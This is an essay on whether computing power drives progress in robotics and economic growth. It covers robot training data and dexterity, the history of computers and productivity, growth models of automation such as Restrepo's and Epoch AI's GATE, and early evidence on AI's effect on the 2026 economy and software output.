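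If 100,000 years of data are necessary, the most direct way to get them is to record people. Generalist's collection grew from 31 to 57 years in five months, and if it kept growing by the same percentage, it would reach 100,000 years in about five more years. At an illustrative $10 an hour, 100,000 years of recordings would cost about $9 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Money alone could therefore provide enough hours, though it would be harder to keep finding new places and tasks to record.

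Existing video is a cheaper source of training data for robots. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Most of it does not show people handling objects, and video does not record how hard a hand is squeezing. A neural network has to infer the finger movements from the images and then translate them to a robot's differently shaped hand.

Developers can generate more training data in simulation by buying more chips. Sartor and Thompson contrast this with teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control, producing at most 24 hours of data per robot per day. Simulation would let computing power substitute for data from real robots, and the claim that computing power drives robotics depends on this substitution. So far, simulation has worked much better for teaching robots to walk than for teaching them to do laundry. Developers are now training neural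 networks on video to predict what will happen next, and they hope these learned simulators will handle cloth and liquids better than hand-written physics does.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that are already doing useful work for customers. A fleet of 10,000 robots that worked 16 hours a day would record 100,000 years of experience in about 15 years, and a million robots would take only two months. But customers won't buy a million robots that can't do the job. Goldberg therefore proposes using conventional engineering, with explicit models of geometry and physics, to make robots useful enough to sell before they have learned much. Waymo's driverless taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, began this way. This approach is close to the hand-built knowledge that Sutton warned against, but it uses that knowledge to get the data that a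 general method needs.

### Touch, hands and batteries

Rodney Brooks doubts that video can supply the missing data. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and that companies hoping to teach robots from video were ignoring the information those receptors provide. He described an experiment in which a woman lit a match in a few seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, it took her about four times as long, although she could still see her hands.

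Brooks also argued that learning succeeded in speech and vision partly because engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record and encode sounds and images. Touch has no comparable tradition. If he is right, more computing power can't make up for this, because the necessary information never reaches the computer.

The woman in the experiment did light the match, so sight and the sensations from her muscles and joints were enough for a slow, clumsy version of the task. GEN-1's results likewise show that robots can pack phones and fold boxes very reliably, at least in a prepared workplace, even though most robots still have little or no sense of touch. Brooks's argument is more convincing for tasks in which the camera can't see the point of contact, such as finding a key in a pocket.

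Robots still perform poorly with human-like hands compared with simple grippers. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that DeepMind's July 2026 model, Gemini Robotics 2, could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time, but could screw one in only 36% of the time and tie a rubbish bag 44% of the time. With two-fingered grippers, it succeeded at general picking and placing 74% of the time. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Kanishka Rao of DeepMind thinks true dexterity is still distant and that robots learn far less efficiently than people.

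Some forecasts have also been too pessimistic. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoids, such as using a key and hanging up a dress shirt, and expected robots to take years to complete them. A San Francisco company's robot began completing them within months, according to Scientific American.

A robot's body improves more slowly than its computer. The energy lithium-ion batteries store per kilogram has grown by roughly 5% a year, doubling in about 14 years, while AI chips' performance per dollar doubles in less than two years. A robot's hand has to fit many small motors, gears and cables into a narrow space and survive thousands of knocks. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in October 2025 that the hand and forearm made up most of the engineering difficulty of the company's humanoid robot, Optimus.

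Even a robot built from reliable parts can break down often. The G1 has 29 joints. If each joint lasted an average of 20,000 hours, one would fail about every 690 hours, or about once a month if the robot worked around the clock. A better-trained model could detect a worn gear and use the other arm more, but someone would still have to replace the gear.

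## What computers have done for productivity

AI agents and robots are too new to show up clearly in economic statistics, but businesses have used computers since the 1950s. If computing power is the main cause of economic change, it should have raised labour productivity, which is inflation-adjusted output per hour of work.

For a long time, computers did not seem to raise productivity. American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, when computers were rare, but by only about 1.4% a year from 1974 to 1990, when companies were buying them in large numbers. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the Solow paradox. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) describes how economists moved within a decade from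 this paradox to a near-universal belief that computers had revived growth.

### A small share of income

Growth accounting, a method that Solow himself pioneered in 1957, makes the paradox much less puzzling. It splits the growth of output into the contributions of each input and a remainder:

$$g_Y = s_C\,g_C + s_K\,g_K + s_L\,g_L + g_A$$

Here *g* is a growth rate and *s* is the share of total income that an input earns. *Y* is output, *C* is computers, *K* is other capital and *L* is labour. The remainder, *g*_A, is the growth of total factor productivity, which includes better technology, better organisation and any errors in the data.

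Income shares serve as weights because a firm in a competitive market keeps buying an input until the last unit adds only as much as it costs. So if an input earns 1% of income, a 1% increase in its quantity raises output by about 0.01%.

Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, applied the method to American business. From 1991 to 1995 the stock of computer hardware, adjusted for its power, grew by 17.5% a year and earned 1.4% of income. Its contribution to growth was

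$$0.014 \times 17.5\% \approx 0.25 \text{ percentage points a year}$$

Output grew by 2.8% a year, so hardware accounted for less than a tenth of the growth.

Hardware's share of income stayed small because prices fell nearly as fast as quantities rose. Compounding Oliner and Sichel's growth rates gives a roughly 2,000-fold increase in hardware between 1974 and 1999, yet its share of income rose only from an average of 1.0% before 1991 to 1.8% in the late 1990s. The increase in hardware raised output by about 9%, which was a tenth of the growth in those 26 years. Including software and communication equipment raises that share of growth to 18%.

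These results depend on Oliner and Sichel's assumption that every kind of capital earns the same net return, since nobody can directly observe how much computers earn. Under this assumption, a personal computer in 1997 had to earn 68 cents a year for each dollar of its value: 4 cents of net return, 30 cents to cover depreciation and 34 cents to cover its falling price. The method assumes that computers were worth buying. If half of them had sat unused, it would still count them as earning 68 cents on the dollar, and the waste would appear as lower total factor productivity.

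Other assumptions give very different estimates. Oliner and Sichel put hardware's contribution at 0.58 percentage points a year for 1996–98, while Karl Whelan, a colleague at the Federal Reserve, got 0.82 by assuming that old computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them. Michael Kiley, another colleague, subtracted the output lost to the disruption that new computers cause and got −0.27 for 1985–98.

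### The revival of 1995 to 2004

In the second half of the 1990s, labour productivity began to grow much faster. Oliner and Sichel divided the increase, from 1.6% a year in 1991–95 to 2.7% in 1996–99, as follows:

| Source of the faster growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---:|
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.46 |
| More efficient production of computers and their chips | 0.26 |
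| More efficient production of other chips | 0.11 |
| Rising efficiency in other industries | 0.32 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
| Slower improvement in workers' skills and experience | −0.13 |
| Total (after rounding) | 1.05 |

Information technology appears in this table both as equipment firms use and as a product some firms make. The first two rows account for about two thirds of the revival. Chip production was under 1% of business output, but its total factor productivity grew by 45% a year, which added about 0.4 percentage points to national growth.

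Jorgenson and colleagues attributed almost 80% of the increase in productivity growth from 1973–95 to 1995–2000 to information technology. Their measure of output also included the services of housing and household goods. They argued that faster progress in chips made equipment cheaper, so firms bought far more of it.

After the dot-com boom collapsed, growth in information technology investment fell from about 22% a year to under 2%, yet productivity grew even faster, by 3.1% a year from 2000 to 2005. Information technology accounted for only 24% of the improvement over the 1973–95 rate. Firms may have been learning to use equipment they had bought earlier, or they may simply have cut staff after the recession, since total hours worked fell slightly. It isn't possible to tell from the aggregate figures which explanation is right.

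Early productivity statistics were also unreliable. The first official estimate of productivity growth for 1996 was 0.8%, but a decade of revisions raised it to 2.7%, so a revival had begun while the published data still showed stagnation.

### Slower growth with better computers

In 2007 Jorgenson and colleagues expected productivity to grow by about 2.5% a year over the next decade, but it grew much more slowly. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found that growth in business productivity fell from 3.25% a year in 1995–2004 to less than 1.5% afterwards. If the earlier pace had continued, business output in 2015 would have been $3 trillion, or 24%, higher. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the total loss since 2005 at $10.9 trillion, or $95,000 per worker.

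Productivity growth slowed in other rich countries too. *Why is productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2022) compared five advanced economies before and after 2005 and found that annual growth fell by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points.

Chips kept improving throughout. The official American price index for information technology fell by only 1% a year after 2004, compared with 6% during the boom, but Byrne and colleagues think the index is badly flawed. For example, research found that microprocessor prices had fallen much faster than the official data showed.

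Such errors could mean that the slowdown is an illusion. If statisticians miss part of the fall in computer prices, they also miss part of the growth in output. But they missed a good deal in the 1990s as well, so bad measurement can explain the slowdown only if the measurement got worse.

Statistics on computer production can become less accurate yet distort national growth less, if computer production shrinks as a share of the economy. For example, if the statistics understate the growth of computer production by 10 points a year when it makes up 2% of the economy, measured national growth is 0.2 points too low. If the error later rises to 15 points, but production has fallen to 1% of the economy because most factories have moved abroad, measured national growth is only 0.15 points too low. Byrne and colleagues found this pattern in the actual data, and correcting the errors made the slowdown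 in labour productivity slightly larger.

Free services such as web search and social media do not explain the slowdown in productivity growth. People mainly spend time on them rather than money, as they do when they watch television or play football with their children, and national accounts have never counted the enjoyment people get from leisure. Byrne and colleagues accept that these services make people better off, but estimate that the gains are too small to make up for the lost growth. NBER's *Is the US Productivity Slowdown a Mirage?* (2016), a summary of separate research, also reports that mismeasured digital goods cannot account for the slowdown.

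The slowdown was also too widespread to be explained by measurement problems in a few industries. After 2004, total factor productivity grew more slowly in about two thirds of American industries, including shops and manufacturers, whose output is relatively easy to measure. I think the case against measurement error as the main cause is strong.

### Waiting for firms to reorganise

Another possibility is that the benefits were still to come. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared computers with the electric generators and motors of a century earlier. In 1900, about two decades after the first power stations, electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery, and an observer could have made the same complaint about electricity that Solow made about computers.

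A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long iron shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The first owners to adopt electricity often kept this arrangement and used motors to turn sections of shaft. That saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, house them on a single floor in a lighter building, and repair one department without stopping the rest.

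*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) shows that electrification had a large but delayed effect on productivity in American manufacturing. Total factor productivity had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Owners had waited to electrify because their old factories still worked and because power from central stations became much cheaper only after about 1914.

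Electricity was only part of the cause. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. One statistical estimate attributes a little under half of manufacturing's annual growth in the 1920s to the new electric motors (2.4 of 5.3 percentage points).

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains the delay by how productivity is measured. Suppose a firm with 100 employees has ten of them spend a year redesigning how it handles orders. It sells 10% less that year, so measured productivity falls, even though the ten employees have produced something valuable. In later years the new system raises sales, and measured productivity rises with no apparent cause. Plotted over time, the measurement error dips and then rises,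 roughly in a J shape.

For a whole economy, the amount by which the statistics understate productivity growth is

$$\text{true growth} - \text{measured growth} = m\,s\,(g_I - g_K)$$

where *m* is the hidden investment that accompanies each dollar of recorded investment, *s* is recorded investment as a share of output, and *g*_I and *g*_K are the growth rates of investment and of the capital stock. If *m* is 3, *s* is 2%, investment grows by 20% a year and the stock by 10%, measured growth is 0.6 points too low. Once investment slows to 5% while the stock still grows by 10%, measured growth is 0.3 points too high. The error disappears when both grow at the same rate.

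In a revised version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that hidden investment linked to software, hardware and research made true total factor productivity 11.3% higher than the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 points a year. Byrne and colleagues put the slowdown in total factor productivity growth at about 1.25 points a year, so even if the official figures had been exactly right during the revival, hidden investment would explain only a quarter of the slowdown.

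Investment in AI was too small to explain the rest. Hidden AI investment would have had to be about three to four times the recorded amount to account for the whole shortfall in GDP growth in 2017. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies spent much less on AI.

The comparison with electricity has another weakness, because the revival of 1995–2004 may already have been the delayed gain from computers. In that case, it was the equivalent of electricity's boom in the 1920s, and the slowdown came when it ended. Byrne and colleagues lean towards this view. By the mid-2000s, companies had used computers to reorganise supply chains from factory to shop, with less stock, less waste and fewer staff. If this lets a retailer sell the same goods with 15% fewer hours of work, and the change takes nine years, its productivity grows by about 1.8%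 a year over that period. Afterwards the retailer keeps the gain, but its productivity stops growing from this source.

### Gordon's case against the computer

The economist Robert Gordon argues that computers were never as important as the great inventions of the late nineteenth century. Electric light and motors, the internal combustion engine and running water changed almost every part of daily life. In his view, their spread made growth exceptionally fast from 1920 to 1970, and growth since then has been closer to normal.

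Gordon also sees sharply diminishing returns to computing power. A writer who replaces a typewriter with a word processor no longer has to retype whole pages, but a computer twice as fast saves almost no more time. This challenges the idea that growth in computing power brings economic growth, because an office's first computer may do more for it than all later upgrades.

He once illustrated the difference with a choice. People could keep everything invented up to 2002, including running water and a laptop, or they could also have the newer devices and social networks but give up running water and indoor toilets. Hardly anyone would choose the second option. But this shows only that plumbing is more valuable in total than ten years of newer inventions. Productivity growth depends on what a technology adds from one year to the next, and running water adds little once every house has it.

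Gordon's record is mixed. In 1999 he attributed the entire improvement in the underlying productivity trend to the manufacture of computers, which implied that using them had contributed nothing. Oliner and Sichel pointed out that revised data no longer supported this, since the trend had improved by about 0.5 points and computer makers accounted for only 0.3. In 2006, however, he forecast much slower growth than Jorgenson and colleagues did, and his forecast was closer to what happened.

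His explanation and David's are hard to tell apart with data that end around 2020. Both imply weak growth for a time, but only David's implies that a recovery will follow.

### Computers, electricity and engines

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in the 1990s. Such a technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and makes invention more productive in the industries that use it. Better chips, for instance, make it worthwhile for a hearing-aid company to look for better ways to filter sound. The company's inventions then increase demand for chips, and the extra sales pay for further improvements to them.

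Computing fits this description well, but so do many other technologies. One list includes the waterwheel, steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine, railways, lasers and the Internet. David and Wright worry that the concept is being applied too widely, since history may be too short for so many revolutions. The label also doesn't show which technology contributed most.

Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared three of them with the same kind of growth accounting:

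| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth (points a year) | Share of growth in output per person |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 4% |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Steam and railways, Britain | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity, US | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computing and communications, US | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
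| Computing and communications, US | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
| Computing and communications, US | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

By this measure, computing had done more than steam and at least as much as electricity, even before the revival. Crafts concluded that economists had expected too much too soon.

Computing's lead over electricity is less certain than it looks because statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and Crafts had no such adjusted prices for steam engines or electrical equipment. Without the adjustment, computing's contribution before 1995 would fall by nearly 0.2 points a year, to about the level of electricity in 1899–1929. However, Crafts may also have understated computing's effect. About 0.7 of electricity's 0.98 points in the 1920s came from reorganising factories, but he included no comparable gain for computing because researchers had not managed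 to measure one.

He did not include the internal combustion engine, whose contribution is harder to isolate because lorries and cars need roads. The economist John Fernald estimated that building the American interstate highways raised productivity growth substantially in the 1950s and 1960s, but that the effect then ended. A second motorway network would add less than the first because it would mostly duplicate fast connections that already existed. Computerised supply chains may also have raised productivity growth only temporarily.

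Electricity and the engine are more likely than computing to have been the main cause of twentieth-century growth. American productivity grew about as fast from 1947 to 1973 as it did in the late 1990s, and for much longer. The computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years or faster for most of that period, but computers were too small a part of the economy to account for much of the growth. Meanwhile, firms were still finding new uses for electric power and motor transport. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of electricity and the engine from those of other causes, such as better schooling.

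### What the record says about "driver"

The case that computing raised productivity is strongest for the late 1990s. Computing accounted for the largest share of the revival in American productivity growth, and probably set it off. The price of information technology had been falling by 3.5% a year, but between 1995 and 2000 it fell by 8.6% a year, so companies bought more of it. Growth accounting alone could not show that computing started the revival, because it measures how much computing equipment firms added but not why they added it.

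Computing may not have been necessary for productivity growth, since firms without computers would have invested in something else. Similarly, one historian estimates that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without James Watt's steam engine, because water power was still cheaper for most users. Web search and card payments could not exist without computers, but productivity grew rapidly without computers for a quarter of a century after the Second World War.

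The years after 2004 offer little evidence that a shortage of computing power was holding most firms back. If it had been, cheaper chips should have made productivity grow faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study suggesting that the training, software and new ways of working that make computers useful were scarcer than the computers themselves. Investors valued a company at up to $11.80 more for each dollar of computers it owned, with a margin of error of several dollars. Any competitor could buy the same computers for a dollar, so the rest of that value presumably reflected these other assets.

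## Economic models in which computing power does the work of people

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that in American private business, labour has received an average of 65% of income since 1950, while information technology now receives about 3%. Growth accounting weights the growth of each input by its share of income, so 10% more computing equipment raises output by about 0.3%, while 10% more labour raises it by 6.5%. If computers could do people's work instead of only assisting with it, an extra computer would count as extra labour.

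Unlike people, computers can also be bought with savings. Suppose machines worth $100 billion earn $50 billion a year by doing work that people used to do. Each year, their owners spend $30 billion of that on new machines, while $20 billion worth of old ones wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 10% a year, and so do its earnings, without any new inventions. This growth continues only if each extra machine is as useful as the last, and economists disagree about whether it would be.

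### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether better computers could push the economy past a point after which growth keeps accelerating. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computers and labour. If each input earns what it adds to output, then

$$\frac{\text{income of computers}}{\text{income of labour}} \propto \left(\frac{\text{effective computing capital}}{\text{labour}}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

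Ten times as much computing capital per worker multiplies this ratio by 1.6 if σ is 1.25, but cuts it to a tenth of its previous value if σ is 0.5, because computer prices then fall faster than firms find uses for computers.

Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which σ is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and capital becomes 10% more productive every year. Capital's share of income slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

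Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with economic data. Two of them were that productivity growth would speed up and capital's share of income would move towards 100% as a singularity approached. But productivity growth was slowing, and the data moved in the opposite direction to four of the six predictions. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper, the tests suggest that no singularity will come before 2100.

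Jones and Tonetti's figures also suggest that σ has been below one. Information technology's share of income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously.

An important limitation of these tests is that they describe computers that mostly assisted people. If AI learns to do a whole job, σ for that job may rise suddenly, and old data would not predict the rise. The approach to a singularity can also look uneventful at first. With σ at 1.25 and computing capital growing by 10% a year, computing capital's share of income would take nearly 40 years to rise from 3% to 6%. If computing capital grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power recently have, the same rise would take about four years.

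### Tasks that resist automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from an observation by the economist William Baumol. When an industry becomes much more productive, as farming did, its products become cheap and its share of the economy can shrink. The industries that improve slowly then make up more of the economy and hold back its growth. In the paper's phrase, growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

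Models of this kind treat output as a combination of many tasks:

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 X_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\,di\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here *X*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that people or machines complete, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, the tasks are complements.

Suppose half of all tasks become free and nobody can automate the rest. A building surveyor, for instance, spends four hours visiting a house and four hours writing a report on it. If AI writes the report, the surveyor can visit two houses a day instead of one, so output doubles. If separate people write the reports and can't learn to survey houses, output doesn't rise.

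Tasks in the wider economy are less rigid than this, because people can often make do with less of one thing if they have plenty of another. The table assumes that the two halves matter equally at the start and that labour is the only other input:

| Elasticity between tasks | Output if workers stay in their old tasks | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (the surveyor) | 1.0 times | 2.0 times |
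| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 32 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

When tasks are complements, making half of them free gives a large but limited gain, most of which comes from the first increases in productivity. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and workers don't move between tasks, making half the tasks ten times as productive raises output 1.8-fold, compared with a maximum of twofold. After that, extra compute for those tasks adds little output, but extra compute that automates another task can still add a lot.

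Growth can therefore continue only if automation keeps spreading. Once automated tasks are practically free, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 1%/(1 − σ), or 2% a year when the elasticity σ is 0.5. This is how Aghion and his co-authors reconcile continuous automation with steady growth.

Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links" and assume an elasticity of 0.3. They estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its subsequent growth in total factor productivity, even if machines had kept improving. To measure which tasks firms had automated and when, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic". The estimate depends on it.

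In their simulations of the future, automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that the delay occurs because the vast majority of weak links must be automated first.

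*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. In both forecasts, weak links can slow growth, but the forecasts differ greatly in how long those links last.

### When output follows compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines an economy in which every essential task can eventually be automated. He assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit and that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of useful work with some finite amount of compute.

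Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while live entertainment may be supplementary. If compute did only some of the bottleneck work, the output of that work would keep growing while the output of the rest stayed fixed. The owners of compute would eventually gain by moving it to the scarce tasks. They would end up automating all the bottleneck work but might leave some supplementary work to people.

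A worker in a bottleneck task is then worth the compute that a machine would need to do the same job. Leaving out supplementary work and differences in skill, output is

$$Y = A(Q + hL)$$

where *Q* is the economy's compute, *L* is the number of workers, *h* is the compute needed to replace one of them and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Compute and labour now add together. Without workers, the economy would lose *AhL*, but it would still produce *AQ*.

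Once *Q* is much larger than *hL*, output grows as fast as compute. Wages settle at *Ah*, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could set up an area without AI and produce what they used to. That argument can fail if they need land or energy that the AI economy has made expensive.

Restrepo's figures imply that people would still do most of the work at first. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower brain figure, eight billion people have a capacity of 8 × 10^25, which is 80,000 times that of the machines. His machine figure is already too low, since the $60 billion of AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 would add about 3 × 10^21 if each dollar bought 50 billion operations per second. If the total is now 10^22 and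 grows 2.5-fold a year, machines would match the lower estimate for people in about ten years.

Even with AGI, economic growth would follow growth in compute only late in this process. A 2.5-fold increase in compute raises output by 1.5% when machines provide 1% of *Q* + *hL*, and by 75% when they provide half. AI can already do some jobs with much less computation than a brain, so growth would start to follow compute sooner.

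If AI also does research, output grows faster than compute. The growth rate becomes

$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

where *g*_Q is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β at 3, compute growing by 30% a year would make output grow by 40%. Restrepo finds no infinite explosion in this case, because that would take an explosion in compute.

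Compute is the main cause of growth in this model partly because Restrepo assumes that the hardest problems are solved. He takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't explain how people would make enough chips. For physical work, he redefines *Q* as a bundle of computation and energy and assumes that computers can control the necessary machines. If robots' hands and batteries improve more slowly than chips, the robots would limit output for a time.

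In the model, the effect on workers during the transition also depends on whether compute or methods are in short supply. If AI can do a job but compute is too expensive, automation arrives gradually as compute becomes cheaper, and workers have time to move to other jobs. If compute is plentiful and only the method is missing, a discovery can automate a job at once, and wages may drop suddenly.

### The GATE model

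Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model that tries to explain where the compute comes from. In the model, a planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on chips and algorithms to maximize consumption over time. Growth in effective compute automates more tasks, which increases output and pays for more compute.

The share of tasks that AI can do rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose, for illustration, that automation starts at 10^31 operations and is complete at 10^36. Each tenfold increase then automates another fifth of all tasks. If effective compute keeps growing about 30-fold a year, the transition would take about three and a half years.

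For each automated task, GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" by dividing the compute assigned to the task by the compute needed to do one person's work. It adds these digital workers to the human workers, then combines all the tasks with the same type of formula that Aghion and his co-authors use, in which tasks are complements.

Growth is nevertheless very fast, because every task can eventually be automated. *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*, an economics podcast, reports that GATE's default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* adds three complications to the model: uncertainty among investors, benefits from research that investors can't capture, and difficulty in moving workers to new tasks. With all three, GATE still predicts 12% growth when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

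GATE's default scenario already greatly overestimates investment. It immediately assigns 20% of world output to AI, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, while the large cloud companies' planned capital spending for 2026 is less than 1% of world output. Epoch AI acknowledges that such results are unrealistic, explaining that GATE lets software replace people in every task without counting the robots and other equipment it would need.

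GATE also leaves out shortages of training data, which makes its forecasts too fast, and progress in technologies other than AI, which makes them too slow. It is most useful for showing what would happen if automation had no lasting bottlenecks, but other evidence is needed to judge whether that condition holds.

### The economy in 2026

Data centre construction is the most visible economic effect of AI so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates that it has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to simulate what would have happened without the boom.

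By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that about 75% of this extra spending went on imports, which add to investment but not to American production:

$$1.3\% \times (1 - 0.75) \approx 0.3\%$$

The accompanying rise in share prices made people richer and encouraged them to spend, bringing the total effect to about 0.6%. Higher interest rates offset some of the gains by discouraging other investment, such as housing. The Fed's model tends to show small responses to any change, as Furman warns in *What If?*, so the true effect may be larger.

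His estimate seems to contradict a much more dramatic one from the year before. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's calculation that American growth was almost zero excluding investment in data centres and information processing technology. The calculation removed this investment and left everything else unchanged, but without the boom the United States would also have imported fewer chips, and lower interest rates would have encouraged other spending.

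Furman's 0.3% comes from people building data centres, not from work done by AI, and would be about the same if the chips inside then sat idle. GATE and Restrepo's model describe the output those chips could produce, which should appear in productivity.

American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth is faster than in the decade after 2004 but well below the pace of 1995–2004. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve find that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity. They think the recent improvement probably comes from causes that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI little or not at all.

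Some of the improvement may not come from technology at all, because output per hour can also rise when firms work their existing staff and machines harder. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity that corrects for this. That measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. Statisticians may revise such figures substantially, as they did those for the 1990s, but there is no sign yet of growth like that in GATE.

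### More code, but few more releases

Software is a better place to look for the effects of AI, because programmers adopted it early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. For all the tools together, the increases were:

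| Measure | Increase |
|---|---:|
| Commits (recorded sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects a developer worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

People still have to decide what to build, check the code and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. If each contributed half, making the earlier stage free would raise final output by at most 26%, as in the table of free tasks. Increasing the earlier stage's output by 180% would already raise final output by 24%, so even faster coding would add almost nothing.

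But the limit can move when AI takes over more stages. The first tools, which only completed lines of code, raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. With later agents, which could also prepare changes for review, the gain was five times as large for commits and three times as large for releases. This is good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but it doesn't show that they are permanent.

The effect on software users was smaller still. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits might be larger.

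### Delayed gains or slow tasks

One explanation for the small national effect is that the gains are delayed while firms reorganise, as in the J-curve. *Economic Outlook*, a newsletter, argues that AI has already increased what the economy could produce and that actual output will catch up over several years.

If so, productivity growth should rise towards or above the 3.25% of the last computer boom by about 2030. The improvement should remain after correcting for how hard firms work their staff and machines, and it should appear first where firms have used AI longest. Software releases should start to catch up with commits, and people should use the new software. GATE implies a much steeper rise, to growth of 12% or more, if AI automates 40% of all tasks.

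The other explanation is that slow tasks limit the gains. Code would keep getting cheaper, but the people who check it and decide what to build would remain scarce, and their pay would rise. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes a forecast from Jones and Tonetti's work that output will be 4% higher by 2040. Spread evenly over 14 years, that is less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. National productivity growth would stay near 2%, and AI's contribution would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

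Both explanations can hold for a while, since reorganising a firm often means removing its slowest tasks. The evidence from coding favours slow tasks as the explanation for what has happened so far. It is less informative about 2030, because the tools studied are already out of date and newer agents can do more of the checking. A few years of weak productivity growth wouldn't rule out a delay, since electricity took decades to transform factories.

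GDP alone will be a poor guide to which explanation is right. In Furman's simulations, the data-centre boom raises GDP by about 0.45% by the end of 2028 if spending stays at the share of GDP it is due to reach this year, and by 0.7% if it keeps growing. If the boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year, even if the AI already in use were making firms more productive.
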